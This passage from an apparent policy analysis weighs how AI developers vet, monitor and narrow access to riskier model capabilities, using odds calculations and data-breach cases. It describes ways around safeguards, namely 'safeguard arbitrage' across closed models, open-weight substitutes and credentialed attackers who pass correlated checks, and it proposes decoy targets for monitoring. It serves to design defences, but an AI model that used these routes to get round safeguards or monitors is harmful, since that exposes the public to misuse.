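The earlier cutoff for a single applicant can also be written in terms of odds. If *p* is the chance of misuse, the program should admit the applicant only if

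*p*/(1 − *p*) < *B*/*H*.

Before the check, the odds that an applicant is malicious are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. A malicious applicant has a 20% chance of passing and a legitimate one has a 90% chance, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, lowering them to about 1 to 2,245. A failure multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8, raising them to only about 1 to 62, so an applicant who fails is still far more likely to be legitimate than malicious.

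A second check of the same quality would reduce the odds that someone who passes both is malicious to about 1 to 10,000, but only if the two checks made independent mistakes. Often they would make the same one, as when a malicious engineer with a real passport and a real job passes both an identity check and an employment check.

Retries also have a large effect. If everyone could apply up to three times and each attempt were independent, the program would wrongly reject only about 10 legitimate applicants instead of 998, but it would admit about 10 malicious ones instead of 4. Allowing retries is worthwhile if *H* is less than about 170 times *B*. A ban on retries, like the one OpenAI used in August, is therefore easier to defend for a dangerous model than for one with mildly relaxed restrictions. If honest people fail because of blurry photographs, though, it would be better to fix the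 photographs than to ban retries.

### How the type of access changes the harm

The same applicant can be an acceptable risk for one kind of access but not for another, because *H* changes even if *p* doesn't. The ratios in this table are invented, and the last column assumes the program's only check is the one described above.

| Access | *H* as a multiple of *B* | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Credits for the public model | 10 | Admit everyone |
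| Safeguards relaxed for defensive work | 300 | Use the check |
| A hosted model that writes working exploits | 5,000 | Admit nobody |
| A copy of the model's weights | 100,000 | Admit nobody |

Credits carry little extra risk because the safeguards stay on, so screening applicants for malice before giving out $1,000 in credits will probably do more harm than good. Copied weights carry the most risk because the developer can't monitor their use or take them back. Hurel and colleagues list "access persistence", meaning access that continues after it should have ended, as a separate risk of working with outside evaluators, and a copy of the weights can make that access last indefinitely.

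*H* also depends on how much a model helps someone do harm. *BioTIER* describes a randomized trial that tested whether AI models from mid-2025 made novices better at laboratory work relevant to virology. The trial found no statistically significant overall improvement, although there were signs of progress on some steps. So many participants failed in both groups that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and models have improved a great deal since. The result is therefore a reason to measure *H* for each new model rather than assume it is small.

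### Monitoring, secure settings and smaller grants

Vetting is meant to reduce *p*. Other controls mostly reduce *H*, by catching misuse early or by giving a malicious user less to work with. The two approaches can be much more effective together than separately.

For the hosted model that writes exploits, assume that *H* is 5,000 times *B* and that monitoring prevents 90% of the harm a malicious user would do. With the check alone, the program does net harm of about 11,000 times *B*. With monitoring alone, it roughly breaks even. With both, it does net good of about 7,000 times *B*. A company could therefore reasonably offer this model only to vetted users whom it monitors.

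The table applies each control to three of the research data failures. The entries are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Control | Pesta's misdescribed project | Borrowed accounts at UK Biobank | Data posted by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter vetting | Might have stopped the second approval | Little effect | Little effect |
| Monitoring | Might have noticed work outside the proposal | Might have flagged the exports, though existing alerts didn't lead to the sellers | Finds the data only once it is public |
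| Secure setting with output checks | Would have kept the data off a home computer, but not stopped the papers | Would probably have stopped the exports | Would have prevented most cases |
| Smaller grant | Could have withheld data the stated project didn't need | Less data to sell | Less data to post |

*UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) also concludes from the listings that vetting institutions and researchers is not enough. But the alternatives have drawbacks too. UK Biobank estimated that checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it plans to automate most of the work. In the meantime it closed the platform to everyone, and some researchers told it they were missing thesis deadlines. Michelman's *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (2026) reports that stricter NIH rules are also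 slowing research and leading scientists to look for workarounds.

Monitoring burdens honest users less, but it requires knowing what normal behavior looks like. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest watching for sudden surges in downloads, access from an unexpected country, or large downloads shortly before someone leaves their job. All of these can have innocent explanations. For example, a scientist who is about to change universities has a good reason to finish an analysis quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest planting decoy records that no legitimate project should need. An AI company could adapt this idea by setting up a fake target outside an approved user's project and checking whether the user tries to attack it.

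Output checks are harder to apply to AI models than to health databases. A health database's operators can release averages and withhold individual records, because scientists usually need only the averages. But a security researcher with permission to test a hospital's software may need the exploit itself, and a reviewer can't remove the dangerous part without removing the useful part. A secure setting can still protect the model's weights, and it can keep the model's answers in a controlled workspace if the whole test takes place there.

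Granting narrower access transfers better to AI models. A company can limit how many requests a user makes, switch off only the safeguards a project requires, or end access when the project ends. *BioTIER* similarly proposes refusing the most dangerous biology questions even from most verified scientists. A mistake in vetting those scientists would then not expose that material. Researchers often can't predict what they will need, so a narrow grant should come with a quick way to extend it.

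### Open-weight models as a way around vetting

One objection to vetting is that a rejected applicant can download another model. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose weights are public, without applying to its developer, and the developer can't see what they do with it or revoke their access. Attackers can also switch between closed models with different safeguards and combine the answers, which *BioTIER* calls "safeguard arbitrage". If the alternatives are good enough, vetting mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules.

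Vetting offers only temporary protection because open-weight models catch up with restricted ones, but it is more useful where the restricted model is clearly better. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models lag by eight months, which would give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, and an attacker who rents it leaves records with the provider.

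Developers can also leave dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a biological model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms did poorly on tasks about human viruses. But further training on viral data improved its performance, so this protection depends partly on keeping the most hazardous data from people who would misuse it. Data that is already public can't be withheld, so Bloomfield and colleagues propose controls mainly for new data.

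The admission rule should count only the benefit and harm that the restricted model adds to what open-weight models already allow. Suppose a malicious applicant could do 90% of the harm with an open-weight model, while a legitimate applicant could get 50% of the benefit. Admitting the malicious applicant then adds a tenth of *H*, and admitting the legitimate one adds half of *B*, so the program can accept odds of misuse five times as high. If the open-weight model allowed the same share of the harm as of the benefit, the cutoff wouldn't change.

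A researcher who wants to study a particular closed model can't substitute an open-weight one. An experiment on an open-weight model can't establish whether GPT-6.2 Astra deceives its users or whether Claude's safeguards work in Kiswahili. As open-weight models improve, giving these researchers access adds less harm but still adds great benefit, so the case for admitting them gets stronger.
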